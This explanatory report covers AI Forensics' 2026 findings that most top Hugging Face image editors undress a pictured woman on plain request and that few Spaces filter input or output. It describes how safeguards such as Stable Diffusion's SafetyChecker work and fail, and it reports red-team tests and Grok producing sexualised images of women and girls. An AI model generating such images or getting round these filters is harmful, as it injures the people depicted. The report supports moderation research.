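# AI Forensics' July 2026 findings on non-consensual nude images and Hugging Face's image-editing tools

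## The July 2026 report and the platform it examined

Hugging Face is a website where people publish AI models and visitors can run many of them in a browser. On 28 July 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies harms on online platforms, published a report on how readily the site's image-editing tools undress a person in a picture. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) gave one plain request to the models behind nine top-ranked editing tools, and seven returned the pictured woman undressed. They also had a language model read the code of the site's most-liked tools for making images and video. Only 3% checked the finished picture for explicit content, and none checked what the user had typed or uploaded. Finally, they published their own editing tools to record what people asked for, and 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise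 sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

None of this work produced a nude image of a real person or a sexual image of a child. The nine-tool test used an AI-generated picture of an adult woman who does not exist. The figure about minors comes from requests that users sent to the researchers' own tools, which returned an error message every time.

Press accounts often ran these findings together. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), AI Forensics found that the models easily generate sexualised deepfakes, "including those of women and children". The summary line of an AFP story, ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), likewise says the platform allows nude images of people, even minors. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* (2026)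 refers to "non-consensual nude edits", though the woman in the test picture was not a real person. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* gets this detail right.

The correction narrows the findings but does not invalidate them. A model that undresses an invented woman in an image will presumably undress a real one, since it has no obvious way to distinguish them. Bouchaud and Semenzin are very likely right that the people who sent requests to the recording tools thought the tools worked, but they have no count of the nude images, of adults or of children, that people actually made on Hugging Face.

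### The platform and its Spaces

The basic unit of Hugging Face is the repository, a set of files stored with its revision history. Some repositories hold datasets. Others hold models, and their most important content is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model and that others can download and run. A third kind holds the code for a Space, a web page where visitors can try a model. The tools AI Forensics examined are Spaces or the models behind them.

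Bouchaud and Semenzin report that in July 2026 the site had over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. When Nvidia agreed to buy the company that September, Nvidia's chief executive gave its size as more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang's figures are all minimums, so the two sets do not strictly conflict. Image editing is one of many categories of Space, and Bouchaud and Semenzin do not say how many Spaces it includes.

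As a harmless example of what happens inside a Space, suppose a visitor wants to remove the background from a holiday photo.

The person or organisation that builds a Space, the Space author, usually has no tie to Hugging Face and need not have helped make the model. The author writes a program and saves it to a repository on the site. Each time the author saves a new version, the Space rebuilds and restarts, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*. The program specifies which model to load, and the weights can come from someone else's repository.

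The visitor opens the page, which Hugging Face serves from its own address, uploads the photo and types an instruction. The author's program determines what the page looks like, often using Gradio, a toolkit that turns code into a web form. When the visitor presses the button, the page sends the photo and the instruction to a function in the author's program. The function passes them to the model and sends the new image the model generates back to the page.

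The program may contain very little else. Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* includes a sample of a dozen lines, which load a model, define a function that takes a text prompt and returns images, and wrap the function in a form. The sample makes pictures from text alone, while an editor also takes a picture as input. The sample doesn't check the prompt or the images, so any check has to come from the program's author, or from Hugging Face acting across many Spaces at once.

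Image models also need a graphics processor, or GPU, to run at a tolerable speed. A Space's author can rent one from Hugging Face, at listed prices from $0.40 an hour for the smallest to $23.50 for the most expensive set. The author can instead use ZeroGPU, a pool of shared GPUs that the company lends for free. A ZeroGPU Space gets a GPU when a visitor's request arrives and releases it when the image is done. Visitors without an account get two minutes of GPU time a day, those with a free account get five, and paying subscribers get forty. A free account can host two ZeroGPU Spaces if it is more than thirty days old and has a verified email address.

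Hugging Face stores a ZeroGPU Space's files and also supplies and pays for the hardware that generates the images. The Space's author decides what the program does with that hardware, and the developer who trained the model determined much of what it can draw.

Some Spaces add a fourth party, an outside company whose computers run the model. A Space's program can send requests over the internet, and its settings can store access keys for outside services, so an author can use the Space only as an interface to a model running elsewhere. Much of the argument about responsibility depends on what role each party has in preventing misuse. Two days after publication, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked Hugging Face to set out those roles for the company, the Space operator, the model developer and any third-party service provider.

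Anyone can read the code of a public Space, which made the AI Forensics code review possible. But users on paid plans can make a Space "protected", which hides its code while leaving the running tool open to the public, so a review of source code cannot cover those Spaces. Anyone can also copy a public Space to their own account, so removing the original would not by itself remove the copies.

### NCII, nudification and CSAM

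Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, including AI-made images, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. One way to produce NCII is nudification, which uses AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes nudification apps as online platforms that do this "easily and convincingly".

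Nudification and NCII overlap but are not the same. A private photograph that a former partner posts online without consent is NCII even if no AI was involved. The nine-tool test involved nudification, but its results were not NCII because the picture did not show a real person.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor, regardless of consent. In many legal systems it includes AI-generated imagery, the subject of the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore write that the requests targeting minors would have produced AI-generated CSAM if a tool had completed them.

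Bouchaud and Semenzin deliberately leave consensual sexual imagery out of their complaint. They do not oppose pornography or erotic art as such, and they accept that people can make AI-generated sexual content in legitimate and consensual settings, although they note concerns about copyright and the exploitation of the data behind the models. They object to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real, identifiable people, which does immediate damage to those people's reputation and mental health. This distinction matters for the headline figures because "sexual" requests include more than requests for NCII, and even a request to undress the woman in a photo is a request for NCII only if she is real and has not consented. Bouchaud and Semenzin concede that they cannot tell how many of the people in users' requests were real and how many were AI-generated.

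### What Hugging Face's rules say

Hugging Face's written content policy forbids this use of its site. *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the policy from an archived copy. The policy restricts sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", as well as "Underage nudity or any sexual Content involving minors". The rule on AI-made sexual images therefore depends on consent for adults but is absolute for minors. The written rules were the same before and after the report. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026.

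Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) already presented consent as a core value and applied it to both what users see and how people's identities are represented.

Under one clause of the policy, users must take appropriate steps before uploading anything, particularly AI models, to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The ConductAtlas index seems to list this clause as a rule for Australian users, so it may apply more narrowly than its wording suggests. The clause does not mention intimate images of adults.

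Hugging Face's documents indicate that a Space's author is responsible for keeping it within the rules. The company's *Terms of Service* (2022) make users solely responsible for the content they post, which includes code and applications as well as images. The company may remove content at its sole discretion, and its content policy also allows it to suspend or close accounts. In an undated notice on the site, *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member posting as no-mad told a Space author that several people had reported the Space. The staff member acknowledged that the author might not control how people used it, but said that the author, as the provider of the service, was responsible for keeping it lawful. The staff member asked for guardrails and warned that the company might otherwise act.

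That case began with complaints, but the complaints procedure is poorly suited to this kind of harm. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a visitor who reports a repository picks a reason and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. A woman who found that someone had used a Space to undress her photo would be describing it in public if she used this procedure. She would also have to know which Space it was, which the finished image may not show. In the letter, Hassan asks how a person in her position can notify the company.

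### Who wrote the report, and what it does not claim

Paul Bouchaud did the research and wrote the report with Silvia Semenzin. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) calls AI Forensics a European watchdog. The group had earlier studied how people on the messaging service Telegram use such tools to automate image-based abuse. Before publishing the report, it sent its findings to Hugging Face so that the company could act first, and it included some of the company's feedback in the text.

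In a disclaimer at the front of the report, Bouchaud and Semenzin say they draw no legal conclusions and ask readers not to take anything in the report as a legal accusation against Hugging Face or any individual Space creator. They describe their work as a non-exhaustive overview of one period. They relied in part on a language model to classify the material, and they accept that some of the classifications, human or automated, may be wrong. The study excluded private and gated Spaces, which are not open to everyone, and the company may have changed its moderation since. Later in the report, they add that they want better moderation and are not accusing Hugging Face of being the source of the tools or the images.

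AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the project page published with the report, goes further than the report and says that Hugging Face itself is "helping users compare, benchmark and optimize" tools for making NCII. The report's evidence for this is text that users had posted on the site comparing undressing services. Hosting such posts is a failure of moderation if Hugging Face knew or should have known of them, but it is different from the company comparing the services itself.

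### Timeline

- 25 June 2026: AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, and identified the models behind the top-ranked image editors. Bouchaud and Semenzin give no dates for the week in which they recorded users' requests.
- 28 July: AI Forensics published the report, and the magazine WIRED ran a story on it the same day.
- 30 July: Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, was referring the matter to the European Commission, to the French police's reporting platform Pharos and to the media regulator Arcom. Hassan's letter to Hugging Face bears the same date.
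- 5 August: AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII.
- 20 August: Hassan's deadline for the company's answers.
- 3 September: Nvidia announced its agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.
- 2 December: the date from which, on Bouchaud and Semenzin's account in July, the EU's ban on nudification apps was to take effect. The European Parliament had approved it on 16 June, and the Council of the EU had still to adopt it formally when they wrote.

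## How image editors produce nudes and where filters can be placed

An instruction-following image editor takes a picture and a written instruction, such as a request to add snow, and returns a new picture that includes the requested change but otherwise resembles the original. It generates the whole picture again, using the original as a guide, whereas traditional photo software changes the pixels a user selects.

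*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such editor, from Black Forest Labs, works. A compression network turns the uploaded picture into tokens, short lists of numbers that each describe a small part of it. A text encoder turns the written instruction into tokens too. The editor adds a third set of tokens for the new picture, which start as random noise. All three sets pass through one network, where every part of the new picture can draw on every part of the old one and every word of the instruction. Over a number of steps, this network turns the noise into a picture, which the compression network expands into pixels. Producing an image of about a million pixels takes three to five seconds.

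The network learns to do this from examples that each contain an original picture *y*, an instruction *c* and the desired result *x*. During training, the developers mix *x* with random noise *ε* in some proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives the mixture *z* along with *t*, *y* and *c*, and predicts the difference ε − *x*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. When a visitor uses the finished editor there is no *x*, so the editor starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small share of the predicted difference until only a picture remains. Batifol and colleagues started with a model that could already generate pictures from text alone, and trained it further on millions of examples.

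The face and pose carry over because the original picture guides every step, and because training rewards results that change only what the instruction mentions. Developers work hard on this. Batifol and colleagues used face-recognition software to compare faces before and after an edit, and their editor preserved them better than its competitors.

In one illustration, an image editor removes something covering part of a woman's face. The photo contains no information about what is underneath, so the editor draws something plausible. Undressing a person works the same way. The photo doesn't show the body under the clothes, so the editor invents one that fits the visible pose and build. The result can do harm because the face is still recognisably the real person's.

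### Why a general editor can draw nudity

To produce a nude, an image editor must be able to change what a person is wearing and must have learned something about what naked bodies look like. Changing clothes is an ordinary use of an editor, and it learns about naked bodies mostly from its training images. An editor can therefore have both abilities without anyone planning for it to produce nudes.

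Developers collect those pictures from the web in very large numbers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research that found pornography, NCII and known CSAM in general-purpose image datasets. Removing only the illegal pictures would not solve the problem, because models can combine things they learned separately. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives this as a reason for filtering out lawful nudity too, since a user might combine lawful features into an unlawful image.

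Developers disclose little about their training data, so the role of sexual images in training any particular editor usually has to be inferred. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators, whose weights anyone can download. Only one report mentioned filtering sexual material from the training data, in a single sentence.

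### Where a safeguard can sit

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | Main cost | Does it hold when someone else runs the downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model's developer | Some loss of general ability | Partly, until someone trains the missing knowledge back in |
| Safety training of the model | The model's developer | Extra training and testing | Partly, since further training can weaken it |
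| Account and access rules | The developer, the host or the operator of a service | Friction, and personal data from honest users | Only as a legal obligation |
| Input moderation | Whoever runs the tool or hosts it | Refusals of harmless requests | No |
| Output moderation | Whoever runs the tool or hosts it | Harmless pictures blocked, and computing time wasted on discarded ones | No |

The best evidence on filtering training data comes from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, trained the first generation in 2022 on web images that included pornography and, as researchers later found, CSAM. The company filtered out adult content for version 2.0, released that November. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where people share models, for modified versions that users had tagged as sexual. They found 37,075 based on the first generation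 and 186 based on the second.

That comparison overstates the effect of the filtering. The site had 0.49 sexual variants for every non-sexual one in the first generation and 0.20 in the second. These ratios imply about 75,000 non-sexual variants of the first generation and only about 900 of the second, so most of the gap reflects how few people used the second generation for anything. The filtering may have caused some of that unpopularity, since users complained that the new version was poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity. Still, the ratio fell by more than half. It rose to 0.69 for the next major version, which Kamachee and colleagues believe Stability AI trained on sexual images again. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says the company applies robust filters to the training data of versions it develops alone, but gives no dates.

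*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) found that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data gave limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The filtering also made the models worse at generating harmless pictures related to children.

In safety training, the developer takes a model that can already draw and trains it further to ignore or deflect certain requests. The learned refusals are part of the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them. Black Forest Labs reports that such training removed 77–98% of the vulnerabilities in its FLUX.2 models before release, and that the finished models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models. An outside firm, Cinder, ran the tests with nearly 4,000 prompts, some of which asked the models to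 undress a clothed person in an uploaded picture. But Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and published the results itself, and it acknowledges that they did not measure what happens when someone retrains the model. According to Kamachee and colleagues, retraining easily undoes most current methods for removing an ability from a finished model, though one experimental method withstood 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images.

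Rules on accounts and access rely on people, rather than software, to prevent misuse. To download the weights from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page on Hugging Face, a visitor must log in, share contact details and accept a licence. The licence requires anyone who deploys the model to use filters or manual review, and the company says in its FLUX.2 model card that it may contact known deployers at random to check. Hugging Face's *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines* also list restricted access and licence terms among the available safeguards. These rules may deter a business with a reputation to protect, but they do much less to deter an anonymous user with a private copy, because the developer cannot monitor that user or recall the copy.

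Input moderation can stop a request before the model processes it. A Space's author can add it, and so can an outside company that runs the model for the Space. Hugging Face could also add it to the Spaces it hosts, but how widely it could do so is disputed.

The text instruction is usually more useful than the uploaded photo for detecting nudification requests, because the photo is likely to be an ordinary one of a clothed person. A nudity detector that checked only the photo would let it through. The instruction reveals the user's purpose, though some instructions are ambiguous unless they are checked together with the photo.

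Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how commercial editors handle both. They paired each of 660 pictures, half of them harmless and half sexual, violent or otherwise risky, with nine instructions. Three of the nine asked for a harmful change in general terms that could apply to any picture. Google's Gemini refused 87.1% of those requests and OpenAI's GPT editor refused 81.6%. The researchers also tested an open-weight editor. Its developer's hosted service blocked 7.2%, and the copy they ran on their own machines blocked none.

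The two forms use the same underlying model, so the difference comes from the surrounding software. In this case that software did little, and the model itself refused nothing. The test only partly applies here because Yang and colleagues counted whether a system returned a picture, without judging whether the picture was harmful, and their instructions did not specifically ask it to undress someone.

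The picture had much less effect on whether Gemini and GPT refused. When a risky picture came with a neutral instruction, such as improving its quality, Gemini refused only 24.2% of the time and GPT 22.4%. They were much stricter with sexual pictures. Across all the instructions, Gemini let through 24.4% of these and GPT 14.8%. Yang and colleagues think this is because nudity detectors are a mature technology.

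Because of this strictness, Gemini also blocked 14.0% of the edits that the researchers considered harmless, and GPT blocked 11.5%. On a separate set of everyday photographs, the rates were 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT.

Output moderation examines the finished picture, so it does not depend on how the user worded the request or in what language. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI measured both kinds of check on the same images. Prompts written to provoke violations of all kinds led the model to generate 685 forbidden images. The check on prompts caught 77.2% of them, the check on images caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%. On these figures, an operator who can run only one check would do better with the check on images.

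### The SafetyChecker

Bouchaud and Semenzin found that the few Spaces that check their output typically use Stable Diffusion's SafetyChecker. The checker dates from 2022 and came with a model that generated images from text. It builds on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions to produce similar vectors for matching pairs. Each vector is a list of several hundred numbers that summarises the content of a picture or phrase.

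The SafetyChecker runs after the model has generated an image and before the user receives it. CLIP turns the image into a vector *v*. The SafetyChecker holds 17 stored vectors, *c₁* to *c₁₇*, each representing a forbidden concept, and measures how closely *v* points in the same direction as each of them. This measure is the cosine similarity:

cos(v, cᵢ) = (v · cᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The answer is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold *τᵢ*, and the SafetyChecker calculates a score:

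sᵢ = cos(v, cᵢ) − τᵢ + a

It flags the image if any of the 17 scores is above zero. The adjustment *a* is normally zero. Hugging Face's published code first compares the image with three additional "special care" vectors. If any of them matches, the code sets *a* to 0.01, which makes all 17 tests slightly stricter.

This small example uses vectors of two numbers and invented thresholds. The image's vector is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Concept A is (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.70, and concept B is (0, 1) with a threshold of 0.75.

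- Concept A: the similarity is 3/5 = 0.60, and the score is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10.
- Concept B: the similarity is 4/5 = 0.80, and the score is 0.80 − 0.75 = +0.05.

The score for B is above zero, so the SafetyChecker flags the image even though A did not match. If B's threshold were 0.805, the score would be −0.005 and the image would pass, unless it also matched a special-care vector, which would add 0.01 and raise the score to +0.005. Stable Diffusion replaces a flagged image with a black one.

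In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor to the Stable Diffusion page, explained that the developers had set the threshold for each concept by hand and hidden the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Hiding the concepts also makes mistakes hard to explain. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes asking for a picture of dolphins and getting a black square, with no way to find out which concept the dolphins had resembled.

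*DiffusionDB* (2022), a large collection of Stable Diffusion images, included explicit ones that the filter had missed. The filter also flagged too many harmless images, so Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, avoided using it in an experiment. It is hard to tell from the filter's documentation how often it errs, because the entries for training data, testing and results in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* all read "More information needed".

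### Why a detector cannot read consent

Even a perfect nudity detector could not distinguish NCII from consensual nudes. If a woman uses an editor to make a nude picture from her own photo, and a stranger makes the same edit without her consent, the two results could be identical in every pixel. They would then have the same vector and the same 17 scores, so software that works from the picture alone would have to treat them alike.

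A realistic picture of an invented woman can look as real as a photograph of a real one, and the SafetyChecker's calculation also doesn't take identity into account. It would handle the AI-generated woman in AI Forensics' nine-tool test like anyone else.

Software can detect nudification by comparing the upload with the result, since the same person is clothed in one and naked in the other. When Black Forest Labs had people label test images as potential NCII, it told them to consider both undress and whether the person was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. Those criteria leave out consent, which the labellers could not have checked. An operator can refuse all sexual edits of people in uploaded photos, which blocks some consensual ones, or look for evidence of consent outside the picture. I expect most general-purpose services to refuse all such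 edits, since that is much simpler to run.

Consent makes no difference when the person is a minor, but the software then has to estimate age. CLIP is a weak basis for doing so. Its developers reported that it classified ages correctly only about 63% of the time on a standard set of faces.

### What newer open models and classifiers do

Checking a finished image with a small classifier, as the SafetyChecker does, is still common. *InGuard* (2026) lists the SafetyChecker among widely deployed detectors, along with NudeNet, which looks for nudity and particular body parts. The same paper describes a newer method that inspects the image while the model is still removing noise, so the software can stop early and save computing time.

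Some developers of open models combine several safeguards. The FLUX.2 repository includes input and output filters, in addition to the filtered data and safety training. Batifol and colleagues had already trained FLUX.1 Kontext against producing NCII and CSAM in 2025. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes using a classifier to remove inappropriate pictures from the training data of a model that generates and edits images. Other open editors still have few or no safeguards, judging by the one that Yang and colleagues ran themselves.

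Separate guard models have also become much larger. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and can judge text and pictures together, which suits editing better than 17 fixed vectors do. Despite their size, these models are not reliable on pictures alone. *SingGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores on several image tests. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 on most of the tests. On pornography, two other recent guards scored 0.76 and 0.82. An author who replaced the SafetyChecker with one of these models could have requests judged in context, but would still have to test how well the model detects nudity.

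### Services that control both model and interface

Google and OpenAI do not publish the weights of the image models behind Gemini and ChatGPT. Every request passes through their computers, so they can apply all five safeguards and change them for every user at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes four checks: one on the prompt, one on the uploaded picture, one on the two together and one on the result. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, the main version of the system showed one for 0.52% of the prompts, blocked 89.1% and produced something harmless for the rest. These are OpenAI's own figures for a fixed set of prompts, and the company has since released version 2.6.

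An operator still has to use that control. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED reporting that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to replace women's clothing in photos with bikinis. The worst case so far involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose image model is also closed. In late December 2025 users used its editing feature on photos of women and girls, and Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

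## The review of Spaces' code and the test of nine image editors

The author of each Hugging Face Space usually decides whether to add a filter. AI Forensics read the code of popular Spaces to find out how many authors had added one, then tested whether the models behind the top image editors would undress a person on request. The test was needed because, as Bouchaud and Semenzin point out, missing filters would matter little if the models could not produce explicit images.

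### The code review

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks. They then reviewed the Spaces that output images or video, of which there were nearly 500, according to Senator Hassan in the Joint Economic Committee's letter. The researchers used GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to check each Space's source code for any input or output moderation built in by its author.

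Developers can write a filter in many ways and give it any name, so a keyword search would miss some. A language model can trace what a program does between the visitor's click and the returned picture, and it can read hundreds of programs in the time a person would need to read a few.

GLM-5.2 found output moderation in 3% of the Spaces and input moderation in none. If the total was close to 500, 3% is about 15 Spaces. In an example of the code printed by Bouchaud and Semenzin, the program passes the visitor's prompt to the model and checks the finished image for explicit content. If the check flags the image, the visitor gets a message suggesting another idea. Most of the Spaces that check output use the SafetyChecker, the 2022 detector that compares an image with 17 stored concepts.

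The complete absence of input moderation is the more surprising result. A basic prompt check takes only a few lines of code and could catch many nudification requests. The developers who did filter mostly used a detector that came with Stable Diffusion, and they may have chosen it because it was already available.

The 3% covers popular image and video tools of several kinds, not only image editors. Some of them work from text and take no photo. These can produce pornography, but they can't undress someone in a photo. The figure also describes only the Spaces with the most likes, which favours older tools because likes build up over time. Less popular Spaces probably have no more filters than the most-liked ones, since well-known companies and labs tend to attract likes and have more reason to be careful, but the review did not cover them.

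### What reading the code can miss

Some safeguards are located outside a Space's source code, for example in the model it loads. A Space that loads a safety-trained model has some protection even if its own code contains none, but GLM-5.2 would have counted that Space as unmoderated.

An outside provider can also run the filter. When a Space sends its requests to another company's computers, a reviewer can see only the call and the reply in the Space's code. For example, a Space that forwarded everything to OpenAI's image model would have its prompts and pictures checked by OpenAI, even if it had no moderation code of its own. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not say how many of the Spaces worked this way. Using an outside provider would not guarantee much filtering, since the hosted version of the open-weight editor blocked little in Yang and colleagues' study.

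A program can also get a filter from a software library. Early versions of Stable Diffusion come packaged with the SafetyChecker, and the usual command for loading them also loads the checker unless the author turns it off. A very short program can therefore filter its output without mentioning a filter in its code. Whether GLM-5.2 counted such cases correctly depends on how much information it had about the library.

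Hugging Face might also have had unpublished measures of its own. Hassan asked the company what review a Space went through before it became public, how the company identified prompts that broke its rules, and whether it maintained "machine learning and/or rule-based filters". Users' explicit requests, including some that targeted minors, reached the researchers' own Spaces, so no platform-level filter stopped those particular prompts. Those Spaces never produced images, so they could not show whether the platform checked finished images.

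Bouchaud and Semenzin accept that GLM-5.2 may have misclassified some of the code, but they give no error rate for the review. When they used a different model to classify users' requests, they checked a subset of its answers by hand, but they describe no such check for the code.

Suppose GLM-5.2 reviewed 500 Spaces and found output filters in 15. If it missed half of all the filters, the true number would be 30, or 6%. For even 10% of the Spaces to have had a filter, it would have to have missed 35 out of 50. If it instead wrongly reported a filter in 1% of the Spaces that had none, about five of the 15 would be false. A single missed prompt check would disprove the finding that none of the Spaces had input moderation, but a handful of exceptions would hardly change the overall picture.

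The review is therefore good evidence that very few developers of popular Spaces had written filters. It is weaker evidence that the Spaces had no protection at all, because that also depends on how the models behave.

### The test of nine models

For the second study, the researchers looked at the image-editing category on the same day, 25 June, and identified the models behind the Spaces that ranked highest by default. Hugging Face calls this default ranking "relevance", so it is not quite the list of the "most popular" tools that Stan describes. For the code review, the researchers used the number of likes instead.

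The researchers then tested nine models by hand. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman and the same six-word request for partial nudity. They did not disguise the request or try to get around a refusal. Seven of the models returned an image of the woman undressed.

The test used one simple request that someone with no technical skill or knowledge of filters could have typed. Seven is a cautious count because a model that did not comply with this wording might have complied with another. Image editors start from random noise, so even the same request can produce different results on different attempts.

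The other two models do not necessarily have good safeguards. A model can fail to undress someone because its developer trained it not to, because it never learned to draw naked bodies, or because it follows instructions poorly. Only the first is a safety measure, although the second may result from a developer's decision to filter the training data.

Stan contrasts the result with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, saying that they refuse this kind of request. They generally do, though users have found ways to get revealing edits from both. But Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report trying the same picture and request on either service, so their test does not measure how much the two services differ from the nine editors.

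### Models or Spaces

Bouchaud and Semenzin write, both in the report and on the project page, that they prompted the models, but much of the press coverage describes a test of Spaces. Engadget reports that AI Forensics tested "the most popular Spaces", then gives the result as seven of the nine top models. Hassan's letter, citing WIRED, refers to seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces.

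Bouchaud and Semenzin do not specify whether they ran the models separately or through the Spaces. Read literally, their account describes a test of the models' capability, and their heading for the study is "Models' capability". A Space's author can add safeguards around the model, so a test of the model alone would not show whether a Space using it would have blocked the picture before a visitor saw it. A test through the Spaces would show what any visitor would have received that day.

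Judging by the code review, the Spaces would probably have returned the same pictures. If each of the seven Spaces independently had a 3% chance of filtering its output, the chance that none did would be 0.97⁷, or about 81%. This is only an illustration, because the 3% comes from a different selection of tools and some of the nine Spaces may have relied on outside providers.

The share of top-ranked Spaces that would undress a person may also differ from seven in nine, because several Spaces can use the same model. The share would be lower if a large portion of those Spaces used the two models that did not comply, and higher if most of them used one of the seven that did.

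The distinction also affects who could have prevented the result. A model's developer can change its training but can't add a filter to someone else's Space, which the Space's author could do in an afternoon. Hugging Face lends many Spaces the hardware that runs their models, and could remove a Space without touching the model. A result about models is therefore mainly a criticism of their developers, and it would hold for the same weights on another website or a private computer. A result about live Spaces would apply more directly to the Spaces' authors and Hugging Face.

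AI Forensics later tested live Spaces as well. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a system that submits a picture of a person to a Space. One program checks whether the resulting picture is sexual, and another compares faces to check whether it still shows the same person. A Space that returns a sexual picture with a matching face can undress people. The system found multiple such Spaces in August 2026.

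This confirms that some Spaces, and not just the models behind them, produced undressed pictures of the person in the upload. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't say how many did, so their test gives no figure for Spaces equivalent to the seven of nine. Their system can operate only Spaces that other software can control. They report that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a web-form toolkit that lets programs send requests to almost any page built with it. The result also depends on how similar two faces must be to count as a match, a threshold Bouchaud and Faddoul call arbitrary, and on what counts as sexual. A nudity detector would miss a picture that put a clothed woman in a sexual pose.

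### What seven of nine can support

Seven of nine is 78%, which sounds more precise than it is. To see how much chance could affect so small a number, suppose that the researchers had drawn the nine at random from all the image editors on Hugging Face. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true share. It works better for small samples than the textbook margin of error, which for seven of nine would extend above 100%. The formula is:

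(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 7/9 and *n* = 9, the interval is centered at about 0.69 and extends about 0.24 in each direction, so it runs from about 45% to 94%. If researchers repeated such a random draw many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

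Even on the generous assumption that the nine editors were picked at random, finding seven that complied is consistent with a share anywhere from slightly under half of the platform's editors to nearly all of them. A very low share is implausible, because if only one editor in ten complied, a random draw of nine would almost never include seven that did.

But the researchers took the nine from the top of a ranking, so the interval does not apply to Hugging Face as a whole. The bias could run in either direction. Top-ranked Spaces may use newer models that follow instructions better, including the one used in the test, but they may also use models from large developers that invest in safety training. Lower-ranked Spaces include abandoned experiments that barely work and tools built specifically to undress people, which Bouchaud and Semenzin found on the site.

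The result for the nine top-ranked editors needs no interval, because the researchers tested all of them. Seven complied, though some results might differ on another attempt. This finding is useful because a visitor looking for an image editor will probably try the first few results. But it can't support a statement such as "78% of Hugging Face's image editors undress people".

### The audit of face-swap apps

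A larger study of phone apps helps show whether the result is unique to Hugging Face. In May 2026, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng tested apps that put one person's face onto another person's body (*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, 2026). The researchers call these apps dual-use because people mostly use them for jokes, but the same function can put a classmate's face on a nude body.

They searched for "face swap" in Apple's App Store and Google Play and identified 420 apps, half from each store. To qualify for testing, an app had to let the user supply pictures of both the face and the body, which left 155 apps. Of the rest, 82 had no face-swap feature, 50 offered only bodies chosen by the developer, and 43 had disappeared from the stores before the test. Others crashed, handled only video, or would not run on the test phones.

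The researchers then used each app as an ordinary customer would, paying where necessary. They prepared four pairs of pictures, each with a clothed person's face and a nude body. The pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin, because earlier research had found nudity detectors perform unevenly across these groups. All the people were AI-generated. If an app returned a vague error, the researchers repeated the swap with clothed pictures only. If that worked, they concluded the app had blocked the nudity and counted it as safe for that pair. If it failed too, they excluded the app as broken.

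| Result | Apple | Android | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
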